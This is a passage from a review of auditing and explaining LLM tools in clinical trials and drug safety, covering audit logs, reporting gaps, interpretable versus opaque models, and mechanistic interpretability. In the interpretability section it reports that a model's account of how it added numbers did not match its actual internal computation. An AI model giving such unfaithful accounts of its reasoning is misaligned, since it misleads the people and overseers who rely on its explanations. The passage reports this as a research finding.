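Noren warns against excessive quality control, and asks whether organisations repeat all of it whenever a new employee joins. The comparison is fair for drafting or sorting but weaker for outcomes, because a new employee's mistakes affect only the cases they handle, while a new model version can affect every record from its first day in use.

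### A record that an auditor can follow

Rerunning an LLM can't prove what it returned two years earlier, because the model may no longer be available and even the same version may give a different answer. The hospital therefore has to save each decision as it happens. The entries below are for the breathless participant, whose emergency note mentioned furosemide for suspected fluid overload.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check |
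|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discharge letter, X-ray report, blood tests, drug chart and clinical notes, with dates | Whether the LLM received the whole file |
| Model version | Provider, exact version, date and time | Whether a version change explains an odd result |
| Prompt | Full text, with its own version number | Whether the question matched the trial's definition |
| Settings | Temperature 0, one run, cut-off for human review 0.80 | Whether staff followed the protocol |
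| Source passage | "Given furosemide for suspected fluid overload", with its location | Whether the passage exists and supports the answer |
| Output | Heart failure admission: yes, confidence 0.71 | What the physician saw |
| Reviewer's decision | No, made after seeing the output, with name and time | Who decided, and whether independently |
| Reason | A later note attributes the fluid to infection and records that the doctor stopped furosemide | Whether the change was justified |

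The hospital should keep the same record even when the physician agrees with the LLM or nobody reviews the case. Otherwise an auditor would see only the errors that someone caught. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026) describes a simple version of this practice, in which a tool that extracts data from research papers stores the models, the extraction date and the data format version with each record.

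Privacy can conflict with auditing. Posta and colleagues' system deletes uploaded reports after extraction, and its operating logs contain file names, times and errors but no report text or extracted values. That protects patients if someone steals the logs, but an auditor would also need the exported results and the original reports. A hospital can keep both under its usual access controls and log only a link to the relevant passage.

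CIOMS recommends documenting each deployed version's code, architecture, training and test sets, and performance results. Developers need to record only the experiments that affected how they evaluated or deployed the system. In the EU, a drug company would declare the AI in its pharmacovigilance system master file, the document that describes its safety system to inspectors.

### What published studies leave out

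Published studies often omit details that their authors could easily have supplied. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024. *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation* examined 43 rehabilitation studies.

| Detail reported | Radiology (246 studies) | Rehabilitation (43 studies) |
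|---|---|---|
| Model version | 28% | 77% |
| Full prompt | 41% | 28% |
| Date of access | 36% | 19% |
| Settings such as temperature | 14% or 17% | 12% |

The rows on model version aren't strictly comparable, because the rehabilitation review counted studies that gave an exact model or version, while Suh and colleagues required the exact version. The radiology paper gives two different figures for settings. Both reviews still show that most studies lack the details another team would need to repeat the work. Other fields have similar gaps. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reports that none of eight chatbot studies gave its prompts in full. In *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research*, nearly all studies named the version but only 13 gave the temperature.

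Reporting checklists had not visibly improved disclosure by the end of 2024. TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for medical studies of LLMs, came out in July 2024. Suh and colleagues found that 52% of the radiology studies published before that date reported their full prompts, compared with 30% of those published after it. Many of the later papers were probably finished before the checklist was available, so the comparison isn't a fair test of its effect, and more recent studies may do better.

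Even careful authors can't always report which version of a model they used. Chen and colleagues gave the exact release of both open-weight models and dated versions of the Claude models. They could give only general names, such as "gpt-4o", for the OpenAI models they reached through Stanford's own gateway, because it didn't return the underlying version. Before a study starts, a hospital that buys or builds such a gateway can require it to report the model version.

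## Whether an explanation should be required before a tool is used

Staff can check a tool's output against the record and measure its error rate without knowing how the tool works. Researchers therefore disagree about whether a tool must be explainable before it is used. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of 34 publications about AI in patient care, found no consensus and no trend towards either side. It also found that many arguments for explainability are based on the assumption that an opaque tool makes decisions alone, although a clinician may be weighing its output with other evidence.

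A rule could demand an interpretable model, or it could allow an opaque model that comes with post-hoc explanations. Some people who distrust post-hoc explanations would insist on interpretable models, and others would accept an opaque model that has passed good tests.

### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for three reasons that developers should use interpretable models for such decisions. First, on structured data with meaningful fields, such as age and laboratory values, interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones. Second, post-hoc explanations can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. Third, when the stakes are high, the harm from a flawed model outweighs the time it takes to build an interpretable one.

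Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, but on data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences were about as accurate. Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one.

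Software found those three rules by searching for the model with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the extra error the developer will accept for one fewer rule, and the developer has to choose it openly. Suppose a five-rule model misclassifies 8% of admissions in the heart failure trial and a twelve-rule model misclassifies 6%. With λ at 0.01, the totals (error rate plus λ times the number of rules) are 0.13 and 0.18, so the software picks the shorter model. With λ at 0.001, they are 0.085 and 0.072, so it picks the longer one.

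Rudin considers two possible laws. The first would ban an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The second, weaker law would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter form of the ban, in which the organisation has to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. According to the paper, this version would probably rarely allow opaque models in high-stakes decisions.

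That burden of proof is too heavy, because failing to find a good readable model doesn't prove that none exists. The reporting rule is much more practical. Once physicians have labelled a sample of admissions to test an LLM, the sponsor can test the I50 code and a points score on the same sample and publish all three results.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* gives a mathematical reason to expect some cost. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can at most equal the best model overall:

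lowest error among explainable models ≥ lowest error among all models

This is correct, but it describes the best models that could exist, and developers have to find one with limited data and time. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. The inequality also allows the loss of accuracy to be zero.

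Rudin's first premise holds up fairly well for structured data. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) cite a readable stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate machine learning methods. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) oppose a general requirement for explanations in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, but they accept that complex models may have little advantage when the data are structured and the fields meaningful. For images and genetic sequences, they expect a real loss of accuracy from using simpler models.

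Free text is different because notes don't come divided into meaningful fields, so a person or program has to turn "gets breathless on the stairs" into "symptoms: yes". Hand-written rules did this nearly as well as GPT-4 on the 2018 screening benchmark, but much less well than an LLM on the German memory clinic reports. People also have to write new rules for each protocol, while an LLM needs only new questions. A sponsor can't assume that any readable model will interpret notes as accurately as an LLM, and often none will.

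The sponsor can still make part of the process readable by having an LLM extract the facts and a written rule combine them, as the German team did. The points score described earlier would require the LLM to extract four facts. If it gets each one right 97% of the time, with independent errors, at least one fact will be wrong in about 11% of admissions, though many of those errors won't change the classification. A physician can check each fact against a single passage and can object to the points assigned to it. But the rule ignores anything outside its list, such as the unchanged heart scan in the breathless participant's record, which an LLM reading the whole file might have used.

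Rudin's argument therefore supports readable rules for combining facts in a research tool, but it doesn't rule out an LLM for extracting them.

### The comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London, the best-known opponent of a general requirement, argued in 2019 that doctors often know that a treatment works before they know why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Convincing theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. London reasons that if tests are a better guide than theories, preferring simpler models to more accurate ones puts patients at risk. He would instead restrict each AI system to the tasks on which it has passed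 tests.

Cinà and colleagues reply that developers don't have to choose between testing a model thoroughly and explaining it. Trials are slow and expensive, and explanations can help developers discard an implausible model before a trial begins. Cinà and colleagues also dispute the comparison with drugs, noting that only specialists may operate X-ray machines because the operator has to understand how the machine can fail. Not knowing why a treatment works may also be a problem for medicine to solve rather than a precedent for AI to follow.

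Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretability because the benefit of a system depends on what clinicians do with its output. This is a good reason to test people and AI together, but it doesn't show that the interpretable system would perform better in such a test.

*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* extends the comparison with drugs to the period after approval. Regulators continue to monitor drugs they have approved, and the article argues that AI medical devices need similar monitoring and, if necessary, withdrawal.

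London's argument is stronger for outcome extraction than for bedside care, because a trial can measure a tool's errors on its own participants, in each arm, and correct the result, even if nobody can explain the tool. A doctor using a diagnostic tool has to depend on tests that somebody else did on other patients. The comparison with drugs is limited here too, because a drug stays chemically the same after its trials, while a provider can replace an LLM, and a screening tool that works for one protocol may fail on the next. Tested accuracy is therefore enough only for the version, task and kind of record that the sponsor tested.

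Rich Caruana and colleagues found a well-known example of what testing can miss. Models trained on hospital data rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. London answers that the prediction was correct for patients who receive standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it for another purpose.

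He is right about this, but ordinary accuracy tests might not reveal the problem. Suppose a trial of a pneumonia drug used a model that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. If the trial used the model to choose participants at high risk of dying under usual care, that rating would be appropriate. If it used the model to decide who could safely go home, the rating could be fatal, yet the model would still look accurate on past hospital records. A clinician who saw "asthma lowers risk" in a readable model would have a reason to ask why. A sponsor without a readable model has to define the context of use precisely and test the tool in that role.

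### Explaining one decision or a whole system

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to create trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when the decision concerns a single patient. Cinà and colleagues summarise the objection by saying that users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for one patient, so they fall back on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues would instead rely on thorough validation, and they see more value in explanations of how a model behaves in general.

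Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog for which a network's heat map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as its map for "transverse flute". Developers often publish only the map for the correct answer, which makes the method look more informative than it is. A trial committee could ask a vendor for two maps of the breathless participant's X-ray, one for heart failure and one for pneumonia. If the two maps look alike, neither supports the classification.

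Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images, because a single pixel has no meaning, while a field in a health record usually does. If an explanation picks out body mass index and glucose, a clinician can consider whether the output makes sense given those values.

This reply partly succeeds. Staff who see that a low kidney result led to a rejection can look up the result and find that it is two years old, an error in the evidence that a heat map would rarely help them find. But knowing what a field means doesn't show how the model used it, and SHAP can give identical credits for two models that would treat the next patient differently. Much of the benefit comes from checking the value itself, and a tool that quoted the result with its date would allow that check without estimating the result's influence.

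Ghassemi's advice on how to use explanations has more support. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of one of her talks, explanations should be used to audit and monitor systems and find their flaws and biases. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey that found organisations often used explanations internally for troubleshooting and didn't show them to users. The drug safety team also used LIME for troubleshooting when it discovered that its triage model relied on drug names.

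### False reassurance

Babic and colleagues object to post-hoc explanations because most come from a second, simpler model that approximates the one being explained. The reasons given may not be the ones that produced the output, so users feel that they understand the system when they don't, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". Changing a few pixels in an image can also change the explanation completely. After a mistake, these explanations may confuse the investigation, particularly when a system has several opaque parts and each needs its own explanation.

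They recommend that regulators focus on how well a device works in the hands of its intended users and require well-designed trials for at least some higher-risk devices. Another suggestion is to let users change the inputs and see how the output changes. This suits a screening tool, since staff could correct an old kidney result and immediately see whether the patient now qualifies.

Babic and colleagues make two exceptions, both relevant to research. Approximate explanations can help researchers form hypotheses to test. And if a model decides who gets a scarce resource, such as a dialysis machine, they would use an interpretable model even if it is somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires clear reasons in advance.

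*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that an explanation doesn't have to replicate a model's reasoning to be useful. An approximation can still improve users' working understanding of a system, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Experiments testing for such benefits have had mixed results so far. Heat maps barely helped clinicians resist a biased model. A traffic light based on other models' ratings may have helped physicians catch planted errors, but it warned about reliability and didn't explain anything.

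Cinà and colleagues add that researchers often misuse p-values too, and that nobody takes this as a reason to abandon significance tests. They favour better training and design. But a p-value has an exact definition, so a teacher can correct a student who gets it wrong. Cinà and colleagues accept that explanations have no such agreed standard, which makes it harder to train people to use them.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that LIME and SHAP let developers check whether a sensitive feature, such as gender or race, had too much influence on an opaque model. Rudin describes how such a check can go wrong, using the example of journalists at ProPublica who built a simple model to approximate COMPAS. Their model depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history were correlated with race in the data, so an approximation could use race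 even if the original did not. SHAP and LIME query the model itself, which makes this mistake less likely, but they also substitute values for inputs, which can still mislead when the inputs are correlated.

A sponsor worried about sex bias in a screening tool would do better to test the tool than to require an explanation. Switching the recorded sex in 500 test records, with nothing else changed, and counting how many answers change shows whether the tool uses that field directly. To find out whether the tool misses eligible women more often than eligible men for any other reason, the sponsor needs experts to label who is eligible in a sample of women's and men's records. Neither test needs an explanation, although one might suggest which field to switch first.

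### The debate within drug safety

Two articles on explainability appeared in the journal *Pharmacoepidemiology and Drug Safety* in December 2022. In the title of one, Manfred Hauben asked whether drug safety needs explainability. The other, by Luis Pinheiro and Xavier Kurz, both of EMA, gave a regulatory perspective. The CIOMS report, which Hauben helped to write, cites him for the idea that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, because the drugs, diseases or patient characteristics in it may point to a new side effect, an interaction or a biological mechanism. It cites Pinheiro and Kurz for the warning that post-hoc explanations give only an approximate understanding of how the data relate to the prediction.

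The pancreatitis reports show that the two points are compatible. Suppose a tool ranks the heart failure tablet highly for pancreatitis, and its explanation also includes azathioprine. An assessor then counts the reports to check whether the drugs are more dangerous together.

| Reports that mention | Total | With pancreatitis |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet and azathioprine | 29 | 5 (17%) |
| Azathioprine without the tablet | 2,500 | 100 (4%) |
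| The tablet without azathioprine | 1,171 | 7 (0.6%) |

If the tablet made no difference, about one of the 29 reports would mention pancreatitis, and five or more would do so by chance less than 1% of the time. The hypothesis deserves a proper study, preferably using data other than the reports that suggested it. At this point it does not matter whether azathioprine really influenced the tool's ranking. The explanation was a useful lead even if it was wrong about the tool, and a perfectly faithful explanation would not have made the hypothesis worth pursuing if the count had shown nothing.

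CIOMS says explainability may not be an appropriate goal for every AI tool and shouldn't be the only factor in choosing a model. Machine translation, for instance, depends on large neural networks and typically doesn't need to be inherently explainable. For other opaque tools, CIOMS wants organisations to acknowledge the lack of explainability and discuss its implications. They can compensate by being open about the rest of the system and its performance, validating it with extra care, and keeping it under human oversight.

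This is reasonable, but an organisation could acknowledge that an explanation is missing and do little to make up for it. CIOMS sets no minimum for how much testing is enough to compensate. Testing also compensates least where performance is hardest to measure, as with the FDA's duplicate removal system.

Some in the field hold stronger views on either side. Ferreira-da-Silva, Cruz-Correia and Ribeiro (2025) object in *Beyond black boxes* that most models in drug safety predict without explaining, and they argue for explainable models based on causes. A readable model isn't necessarily causal, however, and Cinà and colleagues point out that an explanation of a model's behaviour has a causal meaning only if the model itself is causal. Michael Glaser of the drug company GSK, by contrast, suggests that people stop trying to look inside the black box and assess its inputs and outputs as well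 as they can, according to Uppsala Monitoring Centre.

Niklas Noren has moved some way towards Glaser's position. Before the CIOMS project, he would have said that removing names from reports doesn't need explainability but signal detection does, because signal detection is ambiguous and a person has to interpret the result. He still leans that way, but he now thinks an opaque tool might be acceptable if a high proportion of the case series it flagged in the past turned out to be signals.

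Showing that a new tool selects series better than the old method would take a lot of data. Suppose 10% of the series that the old method selects become signals, and the new tool raises this to 15%. Assessors would have to finish reviewing nearly 700 series from each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They would also learn nothing about signals that the new tool missed. Until an organisation has that evidence, assessors have good reason to want an explanation of what the tool found, even an approximate one.

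### Looking inside an LLM

All of these arguments would change if researchers could read an LLM's computation directly. Cinà and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to find which parts of a model are responsible for particular skills or behaviours. In the most relevant medical example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to a short case about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and mildly abnormal liver tests.

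The researchers asked the model which other symptom a doctor should check for, and it suggested visual disturbances. This is a sensible suggestion because the symptoms in the prompt can indicate pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't name the condition, but the researchers found activity inside the model that they associated with it. When they suppressed that activity, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

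The researchers changed the suspected cause inside the model, and the answer changed as they had predicted. This is stronger evidence than a written rationale, which is weak on its own because it may not describe how the model reached its answer. When asked in the same study how it had added two numbers, the model described carrying the one, although its internal calculation worked differently.

The method was far from ready for a clinical trial. The researchers traced the computation using a more readable substitute for parts of the model, and this substitute was only an approximation. They got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even prompts of a few dozen words took hours, and patient files are far longer. At two hours each, tracing 1,000 admissions would take 2,000 hours, while people could read that many records in about 157 hours at the pace Neuse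 and colleagues measured. Methods may have improved since, but anyone using them also needs access to the model's internals, which hospitals don't have for a closed commercial LLM.

A complete trace might show that the model classified the breathless participant's admission as heart failure because of the furosemide. The committee would still have to make a medical judgment about whether furosemide that a doctor gave on suspicion, and later stopped, is good evidence of heart failure.

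### Which purposes need a faithful explanation

Researchers want explanations for several purposes, and only some of them depend on knowing what actually produced the output.

| Purpose | What serves it | Must an explanation be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Check one classification | Passages for and against it, with the full record | No |
| Suggest a hypothesis | Any promising lead, followed by a study in other data | No |
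| Find a shortcut | A suspected cause, followed by a test that changes it | It helps, but the test provides the proof |
| Repeat a study | The full rule, or the model, version, prompt and data | No |
| Answer a patient whom the tool excluded | The criterion and the evidence, or the ranking rule if places are scarce | Only if the tool ranked people or the patient suspects another reason |

The best argument for looking inside a tool is that it may rely on a shortcut. Rudin cites a neural network for X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which indicates the type of machine. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so the word can help predict disease even though it isn't a sign of disease. She believes that an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have revealed this. In the heart failure trial, the same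 shortcut could make the tool count too many admissions at a hospital that used portable machines for everyone. If a heat map highlighted the corner of the image, the sponsor could cover the word on several hundred X-rays and count how many classifications changed.

Explanations can also help before deployment. In *Explainability for NLP in Pharmacovigilance*, Dürlich, Bergman and colleagues (2025) studied explanations of models that triage Swedish side effect reports. They compared the features that influenced the models with the regulatory criteria for a serious reaction. A developer can use such a comparison to check whether a model relies on the wrong features, but measuring how many serious reports it misses still requires labelled cases.

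Replication depends much less on explanation than people often suppose. An interpretable model is easy to rerun because a paper can print it in full. A SHAP chart or written explanation doesn't let another team rerun an opaque model, and it can't replace the stored outputs and records if the model is no longer available.

Patients whom a screening tool excludes have a stronger claim to an explanation than most people affected by its errors. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds the case against opaque tools convincing when the tools act autonomously. If nobody reads the charts of rejected patients, a screening tool acts autonomously each time it rejects one. The review favors keeping a person involved who can explain the decision and hear an appeal.

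A patient excluded from a trial usually needs only evidence that can be checked. If a woman asks why the tool rejected her, the hospital can show her the protocol's kidney criterion and the test result that failed to meet it. If the result is out of date, her doctor can order a new test and staff can screen her again. If it is current, the protocol excludes her regardless of how the tool reached its decision. She would need a faithful account of the tool's reasoning only if she suspected that it had held her to a stricter standard than other patients. The hospital could investigate that by testing whether changes to the relevant details in her record alter the decision, and by comparing error rates between groups.

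Allocating scarce trial places is a harder case. Suppose 60 people with advanced cancer meet every criterion for a trial that has 20 places, and an opaque model ranks them by how likely they are to complete treatment. No passage in the record of the patient ranked 21st can show why she missed a place, because her rank depends on how the model compared her with everyone else. This is close to the dialysis case. A readable scoring rule or a lottery would let the hospital truthfully tell all 40 people it turned away why they were not chosen.
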